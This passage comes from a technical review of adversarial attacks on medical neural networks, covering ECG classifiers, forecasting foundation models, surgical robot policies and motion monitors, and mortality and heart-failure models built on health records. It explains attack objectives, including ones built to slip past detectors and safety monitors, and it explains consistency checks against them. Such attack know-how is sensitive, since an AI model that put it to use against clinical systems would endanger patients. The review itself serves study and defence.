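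x′ = x + average of (θ ⊛ K₁), …, (θ ⊛ K₅)

where θ is a raw perturbation and ⊛ K means a weighted moving average with a bell-shaped set of weights. The five sets of weights cover between 5 and 19 neighbouring samples. The attack then runs projected gradient descent on θ instead of on the tracing itself. This order matters, because the search allows for the smoothing at every step. Smoothing a finished perturbation could average away the very pattern that misled the network.

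The target was a 13-layer convolutional network that sorts single-lead recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise, and is 88% accurate on the three rhythm classes. The smooth attack changed the output for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. For recordings of atrial fibrillation, the attack was designed to make the network report a normal rhythm, an error that could leave a patient without treatment to prevent a stroke.

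Two clinicians then compared altered and original tracings. On average, they judged that 246.5 of 250 pairs showed the same class of rhythm, which supports the assumption that the alterations did not change the correct classification. They could pick out the altered tracing in 95% of pairs when it came from the ordinary attack and in 62% when it came from the smooth one, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's description of the tracings as "indistinguishable" is therefore slightly too strong, but a clinician who saw only the altered version would have even less information for detecting the change.

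Han and colleagues also tested whether such tracings are rare accidents. They added random noise to one altered tracing, smoothed the result and repeated this 1,000 times. The network misclassified every version. The altered tracings therefore fill a region around the original, and a little extra sensor noise would not reliably undo an attack. Access to the data is a bigger obstacle. *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (Medical Xpress, 2020) reports that the researchers acknowledged a hacker would find the attack hard to reproduce on data from a real device.

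Later attacks treat concealment as a goal in its own right. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, first train a detector to tell altered series from clean ones. They begin with strong attacks and weaken them by 20% a round until the detector struggles. The attack then climbs the gradient of a combined score,

J(x, y) − α × log D(x)

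where D(x) is the detector's probability that x has been altered, and α here sets how much concealment counts. The score rises when the classifier's loss rises and also when the detector's suspicion falls.

They tested the method on six datasets and four types of network, and measured both goals with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Efficiency is 1 minus the classifier's F1 score on altered data, and concealability is 1 minus the detector's F1 score. The table gives averages for the iterated gradient-sign attack, two versions of the new method and an earlier smooth attack.

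| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated gradient sign | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| Earlier smooth attack | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| Concealed, losses added | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| Concealed, harmonic mean of losses | 0.819 | 0.800 |

The concealed versions lose little efficiency. But the concealability figures come from the same kind of detector that guided the attack. A value of 0.878 means the detector's F1 score was about 0.12, whereas random guessing on equal numbers of clean and altered series would give about 0.5. The attack had steered this detector to the wrong answer, and a detector the attacker had never seen might do better. The method also worked poorly with a black-box attack, which has no access to gradients.

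### Pretrained forecasting models

Large pretrained models for time series have the same weakness, although the evidence concerns forecasts rather than labels. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six such models on eight datasets, including electricity use, weather and births. The worst case was Google's TimesFM on solar-power data, where a white-box attack raised the average forecast error to almost 50 times its normal level. UniTS was relatively robust, perhaps because its developers had trained it on several tasks at once. Its error rose by 6% to 146%, depending on the dataset.

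Attackers could also choose the direction of the error, making a forecast trend reverse, drift or change scale. These overall changes were easier to produce than a shift in a few chosen hours.

The averages include attacks that could make large changes, moving every point by up to the variance of the input series. For a series with a standard deviation of 1, this limit is one standard deviation. That is ten times the limit in the 85-dataset test, if the series in that test have the same scale.

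A failed gradient attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. The white-box attack, which uses the model's gradients, barely affected TimeMoE, a model that sends each input through a changing selection of subnetworks. Yet a black-box attack that tried out changes and kept those that worked did more damage on all eight datasets. An attacker with less information should not do better against a robust model. The switching between subnetworks probably makes the gradients a poor guide to which changes would do damage.

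Input length mattered here too. When Zhang and colleagues extended the input from 128 to 512 points and let the attack alter half of them, the forecast error grew more than sevenfold, although the longer input made forecasts more accurate on clean data. The most recent points were the most sensitive. This last finding probably doesn't carry over to a skill network that averages over a whole trial, since nothing comparable would make the end of the recording matter more.

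### What a plausible change to surgical motion must satisfy

Many of the 19 variables for each manipulator depend on one another, so someone who edits surgical motion has less freedom than the number of variables suggests. The consequences of this dependence are derived from geometry and arithmetic, not from measurements on a skill network.

Position and velocity have to agree. With 30 samples a second, the step from one position p to the next should roughly equal the recorded velocity v divided by 30:

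p(t+1) − p(t) ≈ v(t) / 30

Suppose an attack shifts an instrument's recorded position 0.5 mm up in one sample and 0.5 mm down in the next. The instrument then appears to travel an extra 1 mm in a thirtieth of a second, a speed of 30 mm/s. If the velocity columns don't include that speed, they no longer match the positions. If the attacker adds it, the columns agree, but the instrument appears to reverse direction 30 times a second, with accelerations of 1,800 mm/s². A gentle sway of the same 0.5 mm, with one full cycle every two seconds, has a top speed of only 1.6 mm/s and a peak acceleration of about 5 mm/s².

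Orientation is even more constrained, because the three columns of a rotation matrix must each have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. When an instrument is in its reference orientation, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding 0.01 to all nine entries gives each column a length of 1.010. The dot product of any two columns, which is 0 when they are perpendicular, becomes 0.020. No rigid instrument can have that orientation. A real rotation of 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree, changes the entries together in a fixed pattern, and the rotational velocity has to match that rotation.

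Other constraints are looser. The instrument arms follow the hand controls, so changing the data for one without the other looks suspicious. JIGSAWS also contains synchronised video, according to *Multimodal Transformers for Real-Time Surgical Activity Prediction* (2024), and a large change to a recorded position would not match it. The gripper angle is the easiest variable to alter because the record contains no gripper velocity to compare it with.

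The gradient-sign methods ignore these constraints. They choose a direction for each number separately, so neighbouring positions can jump apart and rotation matrices can become invalid. A simple program could catch many such edits by measuring the mismatch between position and velocity in every sample and how far each matrix is from a valid rotation, then flagging trials that exceed the range found in clean recordings. This check doesn't require knowledge of the attack. However, noise and filtering leave some mismatch even in clean data, so the threshold has to allow for it, and an attacker can stay below that threshold.

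Designers can also remove some of an attacker's freedom before a network receives the data. *Runtime Detection of Executional Errors in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Li, Hutchinson and Alemzadeh, 2022) converts each rotation matrix into three angles only to make the input smaller, but this also stops an attacker from exploiting the six redundant numbers. Computing velocities from positions, instead of accepting them as separate inputs, would have a similar effect.

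An attacker who knows the constraints can build them into the attack, as Han and colleagues did with smoothness. The attack would search for a small extra movement of each manipulator and compute all 19 variables from the altered movement, so the result would always pass the position and rotation checks. The attacker could still choose seven numbers per manipulator in each sample: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. That makes about 75,600 numbers in a suturing trial, compared with roughly 205,000 in the full recording. If each number could change only once a second, about 2,520 would remain. If the instruments also had to follow the hand controls, there would be 1,260, still more than the 912 cells of an intensive-care record.

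So an attacker would still have many numbers to change, but changing each one might have less effect. The filters of the convolutional skill network cover a quarter of a second, and a slow sway hardly changes in that time, so it would shift their input by a small, nearly constant amount. A realistic attack might therefore need larger displacements than a jittery one, and measuring how much larger would require an experiment.

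A trainee could also mislead a skill network by learning which movements raise the score and making them. No consistency check would catch this because the recording would be genuine, even though the network would be rating something other than skill.

### Attacks on surgical robot policies

The closest surgical experiments tested networks that move the robot rather than networks that rate the person operating it. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three types of policy to control a research version of the da Vinci robot. Each policy is a network that turns camera images and readings of the robot's own position into movements. One task was to pick up a foam fragment from soft artificial tissue and put it in a container, as a surgeon would remove dead tissue from a wound. The other was to push a needle through a raised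 artificial wound. The researchers altered only the camera images, not the position readings, so they did not test changes to motion records.

They compared three white-box attacks. One adds a single fixed pattern, computed in advance, to every frame. Another runs projected gradient descent on each frame as it arrives. The third trains a small network to produce changes that resemble shifts in lighting. Across 620 physical experiments, the policies' average success rate fell by 61 percentage points, from about 72% with clean images to about 11% under attack. With random noise, it was still about 67%. Deliberate changes therefore did much more harm than random ones on a physical robot, as they did with handwritten digits.

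The researchers were less successful at steering the robot in a chosen direction. The fixed pattern and projected gradient descent barely moved the chosen joint in the intended direction, and sometimes moved it in the opposite one. The lighting attack worked better, shifting the joint by an average of 1.9% to 4.6% per step in the foam task and under 1% in suturing. These shifts can add up over a movement, but the attacks did most of their damage by making the robot miss.

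The attacks also differ in speed. Projected gradient descent took about a tenth of a second per frame on the smallest policy and three to five seconds on the others, which is too slow for live video. The lighting attack took 4 to 20 milliseconds. In an informal test, nine students watched recordings of attacked trials and pressed a key when something looked wrong. They took 1.8 seconds on average to notice the slowest attack, which visibly delayed the video, and 5.2 and 6.3 seconds for the other two. By then, the gripper was 12 to 43 mm from its normal path.

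Jin and colleagues tested two common defences, which helped only in part. The first was JPEG compression, which removes fine detail from the images. It raised the success rate in the foam task from 60% to 80% under the fixed pattern and from 0% to 30% under projected gradient descent. The rate stayed at zero under the lighting attack, whose broad changes survive compression. The second defence, training on attacked images, lowered the success rate with clean images from 90% to 30%. Each figure comes from ten trials, so one more success would raise it by ten percentage points.

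No hospital yet uses such policies for surgery. The attacks also require someone to read the policy's weights and alter its video feed, which is more plausible when surgery is done over a public network than when the robot's console is in the same room.

### Monitors for unsafe motion

Some networks already take the same kinematic data as a skill model and raise an alarm when a movement looks wrong. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Yasar and Alemzadeh, 2020) describes one with two stages. An LSTM first identifies the current gesture, such as pulling the suture. A second network, trained for that gesture, then classifies the motion as safe or unsafe. Training a separate network for each gesture makes sense because a movement that is normal in one gesture can be a mistake in another.

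For the JIGSAWS suturing trials, they labelled 144 of 793 gestures as erroneous from the video, and the monitor reached an F1 score of 0.76. They also simulated another surgical robot, the Raven II, moving a block, and injected 651 faults into its gripper angles and positions. Of these, 498 made the robot drop the block or fail to release it. The monitor's F1 score in the simulation was 0.88. Changes to the gripper angle, which is also the easiest variable to falsify in a recording, caused more failures than changes to position.

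Li and colleagues improved error detection on JIGSAWS with paired networks, which compare a stretch of motion with examples of normal motion and take a majority vote. They report overall F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.95 for the paired networks and 0.86 and 0.87 for single networks. All four figures equal the network's score on its best gesture, pulling the suture, so the true overall scores must be lower. Weighting the five gestures in the results by their number of errors gives about 0.91 and 0.92 for the paired networks and 0.82 and 0.78 for the single ones. The paired networks still score higher, but all the tests used held-out trials by surgeons who also appeared in the training data.

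A monitor of this kind could detect an attack that makes the robot move badly. It is a poor safeguard against a falsified skill recording, because it learns to recognise surgical mistakes, and a recording altered to look more expert need not contain any. Yasar and Alemzadeh describe some of their injected faults as malicious, but they did not design these faults to evade the monitor.

Results from another medical device suggest that someone could mislead models of surgical motion with small input changes. *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, 2022) applied the fast gradient sign method to networks that check the commands of simulated insulin pumps. In one example, a tiny change switched a network's verdict from "unsafe" with 93% confidence to "safe" with more than 99.9%. Penalising the networks during training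 for contradicting medical rules, such as the rule to stop insulin when blood glucose is very low, reduced the share of verdicts that flipped by up to 54% on average. Rules about positions, velocities and rotations could serve the same purpose for surgical motion.

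## How networks predict risk from health records

A surgical robot records all of its variables thirty times a second, but hospital staff take measurements when a patient seems to need them. Software therefore has to arrange these measurements into a regular table before a network can make predictions. Each step in building the table discards some information and affects how far one wrong entry can spread. Models that read diagnosis codes need fewer steps, but those steps also discard detail.

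### From raw entries to a probability of death

The MIMIC-III database covers more than 45,000 intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It includes vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, procedures, diagnosis codes and staff notes. Sun and colleagues extracted 37,559 time series from the database. An imaginary patient can illustrate their steps. Staff measure the patient's blood lactate, which often rises when tissues lack oxygen. The three results over 48 hours are 2.0 at hour 6, 2.4 at hour 20 and 4.6 at hour 41.

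The software first aligns the records by hour, averaging all readings of the same measurement within each hour. Heart rates of 60 and 140 become 100, and the swing between them is lost. Averaging also reduces the effect of an altered entry. If a nurse charts four heart rates in an hour and one is wrong by 20 beats per minute, the hourly average is wrong by only 5. A laboratory test usually has only one result in an hour, so an error there keeps its full size.

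The software then fills the 45 hours without a lactate result with the patient's own mean, 3.0. This hides most of the rise and the fact that nobody ordered the test in those hours. That fact can be informative, since a test may be missing because the clinician judged it unnecessary (Zheng, 2026, *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*). Harutyunyan and colleagues preserve this information by giving their network an extra marker, but the 19 columns of Sun and colleagues contain only measurements. Mean filling also spreads errors. If someone changes the third result to 1.6, the mean falls to 2.0 and 46 cells change. If the software repeated the last known value instead, the same edit would change only the eight cells from hour 41 onwards.

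The software next removes outliers to catch faulty entries. For each variable, it finds the quartiles over all patients and hours, and rejects values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the lower quartile or above the upper one. If the quartiles for lactate are 1.2 and 2.4, the upper limit is 2.4 + 1.5 × 1.2 = 4.2. The software then rejects the true reading of 4.6, the most alarming number in the record, and replaces it with the previous hour's value.

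| Third reading as entered | Value in the 45 filled hours | Value at hour 41 after outlier removal |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 (correct) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.6 (altered) | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 7.6 (mistyped) | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In the last row, the software removes the mistyped 7.6 but not its effect on the mean, because it filled in missing values first. Removing outliers before filling would prevent this but would also remove the last remaining information about the true 4.6.

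Each record is padded or cut to 48 hours. Half of the series last 32 hours or less, and these get rows of a special masking value at the beginning. Series longer than 48 hours lose their oldest hours. An altered entry in a lost hour can still affect the prediction, because it contributed to the mean that filled the later gaps. Every series ends in row 48, so if a record runs until discharge or death, the network works from the patient's final hours. Predicting the outcome from those hours is easier than predicting it soon after admission.

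Scaling values to the range from 0 to 1 removes their units and any sign of which values are medically normal, but keeps their order and relative distances. Without the outlier rule, one implausible entry could set one end of the scale and squeeze everyone else's values into a narrow band.

The LSTM condenses the 48 rows into 128 numbers. These pass through a layer of 32 units and then a layer of two, and softmax converts the two outputs into probabilities of survival and death. An altered cell can affect the result through any later memory update. The attack by Sun and colleagues changes cells in the finished grid, so the earlier steps cannot remove or alter those changes, as they could with a false chart entry.

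The network's output needs one more correction before it can be read as a risk. Only 11.1% of the patients died, so Sun and colleagues trained the network on balanced sets, in which half the patients died and about seven in eight survivors were left out. If the network's probabilities are accurate for such data, the odds of death in the full population are the network's odds times 0.111/0.889, or about 0.125. An output of 0.5 then means a risk of 11%, and an output of 0.8 means 33%. This helps explain why most of the network's alarms are false at a threshold of 0.5.

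### Diagnosis codes in RETAIN

RETAIN, the attention model of Choi and colleagues, predicts heart failure from visits instead of hourly measurements. Patients in their data average 54 visits, with about three codes per visit. Preprocessing again removes detail. Standard grouping tables reduce roughly 14,000 diagnosis codes to 283 groups and shrink the lists of drugs and procedures in the same way, leaving 615 inputs in total. Replacing a diagnosis with another from the same group therefore doesn't change the network's input, a protection that models using ungrouped codes lack.

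RETAIN then makes its prediction in five steps:

1. It adds up learned vectors for the codes in visit j to get a visit vector v_j.
2. A recurrent network goes through the visits from last to first and gives each a score. Softmax turns the scores into visit weights α_j that add up to 1.
3. A second recurrent network, also running backwards, produces a vector β_j for each visit, with entries between −1 and 1. These entries strengthen, weaken or reverse the parts of the visit vector.
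4. The model forms the weighted sum c = α_1 (β_1 ⊙ v_1) + … + α_T (β_T ⊙ v_T), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.
5. It multiplies c by a final set of weights w, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability.

Everything after the attention weights is addition and multiplication, so the logit splits exactly into one contribution per code:

contribution of code k in visit j = α_j × w · (β_j ⊙ e_k)

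Here e_k is the vector for code k, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the part after α_j is 1.5 for heart valve disease. The code then adds 0.9 to the logit in a recent visit with a weight of 0.6, but only 0.15 in an old visit with a weight of 0.1.

These contributions do not give the effect of deleting a code. The formula holds α and β fixed, but the two recurrent networks compute these weights from the codes, so deleting a code changes them too. Because the visit weights must add up to 1, inserting a visit also takes weight away from the others.

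Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on 3,884 patients with heart failure and 28,903 without, using records from the 18 months before diagnosis. RETAIN and an ordinary recurrent network both reached an AUC of 0.871. Logistic regression on counts of each code reached 0.790, and a small network on the same counts reached 0.826. The order of visits probably accounts for part of the difference, because the counts discard it.

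RETAIN's prediction for one patient depended on the order of visits. Earlier visits concerned skin problems, and later ones a rhythm disorder, valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. RETAIN estimated the risk of heart failure at 24.7%. When the researchers reversed the visits, the estimated risk fell to 9.0%, whereas a model based on counts would have given the same estimate for both orders. Adding two drugs for the rhythm disorder to the original record lowered the estimate to 21.7%. Choi and colleagues suggest that proper medication can reduce a patient's risk, but the experiment can't show this because they changed the record, not the patient's treatment. The model had only learned which codes tend to occur with heart failure.

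### What SAnD and HiTANet change

An LSTM has to process hour 1 before hour 2. *Attend and Diagnose* (Song, Rajan and colleagues, 2017) presents SAnD, a network designed for measurement grids that doesn't have this constraint. SAnD compares each hour directly with a limited number of earlier ones, so a computer can process all hours at once. The relevance score for two hours is the dot product of their vectors. SAnD computes eight sets of attention weights in parallel, which can pick up different relations between hours.

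SAnD represents the order of the hours by adding a position vector to each one, taken from a randomised table that stays the same during training and prediction. It then condenses the hours into a fixed number M of summary slots. An hour whose relative position is s contributes to slot m with weight (1 − |s − m|/M)². With 24 hours and 12 slots, hour 12 falls at position 6, so its weight is 1 in slot 6, 0.84 in slot 7 and 0.25 in slot 12. Each slot therefore mainly represents one part of the day, and altering an hour affects nearby slots most.

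On the MIMIC-III mortality benchmark, SAnD had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.854 for an LSTM. SAnD was slightly worse at recognising 25 kinds of illness, and when both models trained on several tasks together, the LSTM had the higher AUC for mortality. The abstract's claim that SAnD outperforms LSTMs in all tasks is therefore too strong. SAnD's clearer advantage is speed. Sun and colleagues reported a higher AUC of 0.909, but they prepared the records differently, and aligning the data to the end of each record may have made the task easier.

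HiTANet accounts for the uneven gaps between visits. Some earlier models give older information less influence as the gap grows. One example, described in *Recent Advances in Predictive Modeling with Electronic Health Records* (2024), is T-LSTM, which builds this decay into the memory of an LSTM. But an old heart attack may matter more than last month's sore throat. According to *Modeling Long-term Dependencies and Short-term Correlations in Patient Journey Data* (2022), HiTANet avoids automatic decay because a patient's health can improve and worsen at different times.

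*HiTANet* (2020) uses a transformer to combine each visit with its timing and compute a local weight for it. A second attention step gives the visit a global weight, which reflects the times that matter most for this patient and disease. The model combines both weights to summarize the patient. Because dates are part of the input, a wrong visit date could change HiTANet's prediction even if every code is correct. The same error would change the prediction of the basic version of RETAIN only if it changed the order of visits.

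It is unclear how much the timing helps. On three datasets, HiTANet's F1 score was over 7% better than the best of twelve competing models, but those models also differed from it in other ways. Choi and colleagues added visit dates to RETAIN and gained only 0.003 in AUC. *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) later used RETAIN, SAnD and HiTANet as targets for attacks on diagnosis codes from insurance claims, so SAnD also works on data it was not designed for.

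### Survival models and the C-index

A survival model predicts when an event will happen, whereas the models so far predict whether it will. It usually outputs a curve S(t), the probability that the event has not happened by time t.

Many patients leave the data before the event. Someone who moves away after six months may die in month seven or live for decades. Such a patient is censored, meaning that only a lower limit on the time to the event is known. A yes-or-no classifier has to drop censored patients or label them as survivors, which may be wrong. A survival model can use the months in which they were observed. For a patient who died in month 4, training rewards a high predicted probability of death in that month. For a patient censored at month 6, it rewards a high S(6), the predicted probability of surviving past month 6, and makes no assumption about later months.

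*Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* compares two models for predicting liver cancer in patients with fatty liver disease. DeepHit accounts for censoring and for competing risks, which are events such as a fatal stroke that prevent liver cancer from developing, but it uses only the patient's initial condition. RETAIN uses changes over time but does not account for censoring.

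The C-index measures whether a survival model ranks patients correctly. Consider three patients:

| Patient | What happened | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | died in month 4 | 0.7 |
| B | left the study alive in month 6 | 0.8 |
| C | died in month 10 | 0.3 |

A died while B and C were still alive, so the model should predict a higher risk for A than for either of them. B and C cannot be compared, because B may have died before or after month 10. Of the two comparable pairs, the model ranks A and C correctly but A and B wrongly, so the C-index is 1/2, the value expected from random guessing. If an altered record lowered B's predicted risk to 0.6, the C-index would rise to 1.

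With thousands of patients, altering one record hardly affects the C-index. The C-index also depends only on how patients rank by predicted risk, so an error that halved everyone's predicted risk would leave it unchanged, even though doctors who acted on those predictions might miss many patients in danger.

### Foundation models for structured records

RETAIN needs training examples labelled with the disease it will predict. A foundation model first learns from records without these labels, and researchers then use it for many different predictions. Before training, software converts each record into a sequence of tokens, much as it splits text into pieces of words for a language model.

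Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, compared ways of turning health records into tokens, using records of two million patients from a children's hospital in Toronto. They divided each kind of measurement into ten bands with roughly equal numbers of values. One method uses a single token for "glucose, third band". Another uses one token for glucose and a second for the band, so the network has to learn that a high band means something different for glucose than for creatinine, a measure of kidney function. The single token gave a higher AUC on 73 of 74 prediction tasks. The average gain was only 0.008, but training took 39.5% less computation.

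Because measurements are grouped into bands, many small changes have no effect on these models' output, while others may change it a lot. If one band ends at 140, changing a measurement from 139 to 141 produces a different token, but changing it from 141 to 150 may not.

Guo and colleagues pretrain their network to predict the next token from those before it. To predict risk, they feed in a patient's history up to midnight on the day of admission, or up to the midnight before discharge when the outcome is readmission. They then train a logistic regression for each outcome on the 768 numbers that the network computes at the last event. Using the patient's age in days as the position of each token improved the AUC by 0.003 compared with using only the order of the tokens, the same small gain that Choi and colleagues had found for visit dates.

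The model lost accuracy when it was transferred from Toronto to a hospital in Boston, where the patients were adults and about 70% of the codes in the records were missing from the Toronto vocabulary. The best transferred model had an average AUC of 0.815 on 13 tasks, compared with 0.842 for a model trained on the Boston data.

*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models from the records company Epic and its partners. The models were trained on a much larger scale, using 115 billion events from 118 million patients. Comet simulates many possible futures for a patient by extending the record one token at a time. The estimated risk is the share of those futures that contain the event, so no separate classifier is needed. If three of 20 futures include a stroke, the estimated risk is 15%, with a typical chance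 error of about 8 percentage points, which more simulations would reduce.

On 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or beat models trained for each task, and larger versions did better. The exceptions included every diagnosis task for patients treated for high cholesterol, and Waxler and colleagues could not explain why the specialised models did better there. The largest Comet model still had an AUC of 0.93 in predicting whether a diagnosis of chronic heart failure would appear in these patients' records within a year of a change in treatment.

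Recent work also shows how much such results depend on how models are trained and evaluated. A patient with diabetes gets the same code at visit after visit, so predicting it again is easy. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) warns that these repeats inflate performance unless researchers count new diagnoses separately. Its model, RAVEN, predicts the events of the whole next visit and discourages mere repetition. In *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026) changed only how they combined patients' records into training sequences. Their best method improved the F1 score by a relative 9.3% on four tasks from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III.

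A foundation model also needs suitable training data. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours of intensive care. A GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) trained on intensive-care data reached an AUC of 0.878, and plain hourly averages gave 0.854. Moment, a foundation model trained on 13 million time series of all kinds and not adapted to medicine, reached 0.734.

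### Research models and models in hospital use

None of these models guided the care of the patients they were tested on. Waxler and colleagues describe clinical decision support as a potential use of Comet. Zheng cites a review of 84 foundation models for health records, which concluded that most evaluations provide little evidence of whether the models would be useful to a health system.

Hundreds of American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its first version was a logistic regression rather than a deep network. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on records from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, which nobody had tampered with. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.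 At the alert threshold the study examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Epic later overhauled the model, so these figures apply to the first version.

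## Altering vital signs and laboratory values

The Michigan test used unaltered records. Earlier, in 2018, Sun and colleagues had measured how little of a record must change to reverse a mortality prediction. They tested their own LSTM, which predicts death in hospital from 912-cell records, and hoped to find the values that staff should measure with particular care.

### How the attack picks its cells

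An attack that shifts all 912 cells at once can keep each change very small, but it doesn't single out any measurement. Sun and colleagues therefore search for an altered record X′ that solves

minimise max( z₁(X′) − z₂(X′), −κ ) + λ × ‖X′ − X‖₁

Here z₁ is the logit of the current prediction and z₂ is the logit of the opposite one. The first term falls as the current prediction weakens and reaches zero when the two outcomes are equally likely. The constant κ sets how far past that point the search goes, and researchers commonly set it to 0. The second term is the L1 norm of the change multiplied by a penalty λ.

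Suppose the logits differ by 1.0, and closing the gap takes changes that add up to 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the objective is 0.05 for the altered record and 1.0 for the original, so the search alters the record. With λ = 3, the objective for the altered record rises to 1.5, so leaving the record unchanged gives the lower value. In practice, Sun and colleagues found that a higher penalty concentrated the attack on fewer cells with larger changes, and a very high one made it fail.

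They solve the problem with iterative soft thresholding, as in an earlier attack on image classifiers, *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017). Each round first moves every cell a small step in the direction that lowers J, the first term of the objective. A thresholding function S then pulls the cells back towards their original values:

X′(i+1) = S( X′(i) − α × ∇J(X′(i)) )

The paper prints this function as S(a) = max(a − λ, 0), which does not match its own description. According to the text, a cell returns to its original value if it has moved by less than λ. The printed formula instead subtracts λ from the value of the cell itself, whether or not the attack has moved it, and so shrinks the whole record towards zero. Chen and colleagues give a version that fits the text. For a cell with original value x, it shrinks the deviation d = a − x:

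S(a) = x + sign(d) × max(|d| − λ, 0)

It then limits the result to between 0 and 1. The table shows one round for four invented cells, with λ = 0.01.

| Cell | Original | After the gradient step | Printed formula | Signed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.500 | 0.530 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| Creatinine | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.365 | 0.385 |
| Temperature | 0.600 | 0.606 | 0.596 | 0.600 |
| Platelets | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.290 | 0.300 |

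The printed formula changes all four cells, including the platelet count, which does not affect the prediction in this example. After 30 rounds, the platelet count would be zero. The signed formula changes only sodium and creatinine. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because the published results show most cells unchanged, which that formula could not produce.

Under the signed formula, an unaltered cell changes only if a single gradient step exceeds λ, so the attack alters the cells to which the prediction is most sensitive. The function subtracts λ again in every later round, so a cell whose influence fades drifts back to its original value.

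The search stops as soon as the prediction changes. Sun and colleagues repeat it with different penalties, which gives several altered records per patient, and keep the one with the lowest perturbation distance score:

D = √( M² + 2P² )

M is the largest change to any cell and P is the share of cells changed. A record with M = 0.15 and P = 0.03 scores 0.156. Spreading the attack over 20% of the cells with changes of at most 0.05 gives 0.287, and concentrating it on 1% with changes up to 0.30 gives 0.300, so the first record has the lowest and therefore best score. The factor of 2 is meant to favour sparse attacks, but it hardly matters once an attack is sparse. P adds only 0.006 to the first record's score, and the rest comes from M.

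### How easily predictions changed

The attack changed more than half of the correct survival predictions to death by altering 3% of the cells, about 27 of 912, each by less than 0.15 of the scaled range. Sun and colleagues also report an average change of less than 0.02, probably over the altered cells only, because an average over all 912 could not exceed 0.03 × 0.15 = 0.0045. If so, most of the 27 changes were much smaller than the largest one.

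The attack can reverse a label with only a small change in estimated risk. It stops just past an output of 0.5, which means a risk of about 11% after the correction for balanced training data. An output of 0.3 means about 5%, so moving a patient from 0.3 to just over 0.5 roughly doubles a low estimated risk. This still produces a false alarm in a ward that acts on the alarm alone, but a doctor who sees the corrected percentage might not treat the patient differently.

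Most of the altered cells were in the most recent hours. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM's memory, which can lose older information before the final prediction. Padding probably contributes too, because it fills at least the first 16 rows in half of the records. If the network skips these rows, as it should, changing them can't affect the prediction. For a 32-hour stay, 27 altered cells are 3% of the record with padding included, but 4.4% of the 608 cells that hold patient data.

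Changing a prediction from death to survival was harder than the reverse. *RADAR*, a later paper on detecting altered records, found the same and attributes it to the scarcity of deaths in the data, which makes a network confident when it does predict one. That can't be the full explanation, because Sun and colleagues trained on equal numbers of deaths and survivors and still found this difference. Perhaps dying patients' records contain several abnormal values that support the same prediction, so an attack has to offset more of them.

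### Whether 0.15 is a small change

Converting the figure of 0.15 to clinical units requires an assumption, because Sun and colleagues don't publish the range they used for each variable. If sodium runs from 125 to 150 mmol/L after outlier removal, a change of 0.15 is 0.15 × 25 = 3.75 mmol/L. This range is plausible, since about 95% of the 11,125 intensive-care patients in *Prognostic consequences of borderline dysnatremia* (Darmon, Diconne and colleagues, 2013) had a sodium level within it on admission.

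A sodium difference of 3.75 mmol/L is small by laboratory standards. In tests of American laboratories, a sodium result may deviate from the target value by up to 4 mmol/L, according to the American Proficiency Institute's *CLIA Regulated Analytes* (2026). Two successive results can also differ by 3.75 mmol/L without any real change in the patient. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* reports that normal variation in sodium rarely exceeds 3.35%, or 4.7 mmol/L at a level of 140 mmol/L.

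Sodium is the most favourable case, though. The next table applies the same conversion to three other variables, again with assumed ranges.

| Measurement | Assumed range | 0.15 of the range | Permitted laboratory deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 125–150 mmol/L | 3.75 | 4 |
| Potassium | 2.8–5.4 mmol/L | 0.39 | 0.3 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure | 20–60 mmHg | 6 | 5 |
| Blood pH | 7.20–7.60 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

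The other three changes exceed the permitted deviation. They would fall within it only if the ranges were narrower than 2.0 mmol/L for potassium, 33 mmHg for carbon dioxide and 0.27 for pH.

Changes can be compared with the differences between patients without assuming units. The outlier rule keeps values within 1.5 interquartile ranges of the quartiles, so the full scale covers at most four interquartile ranges. A change of 0.15 can therefore be as large as 0.6 of an interquartile range. For sodium, that is more than half the difference between patients at the lower and upper quartiles.

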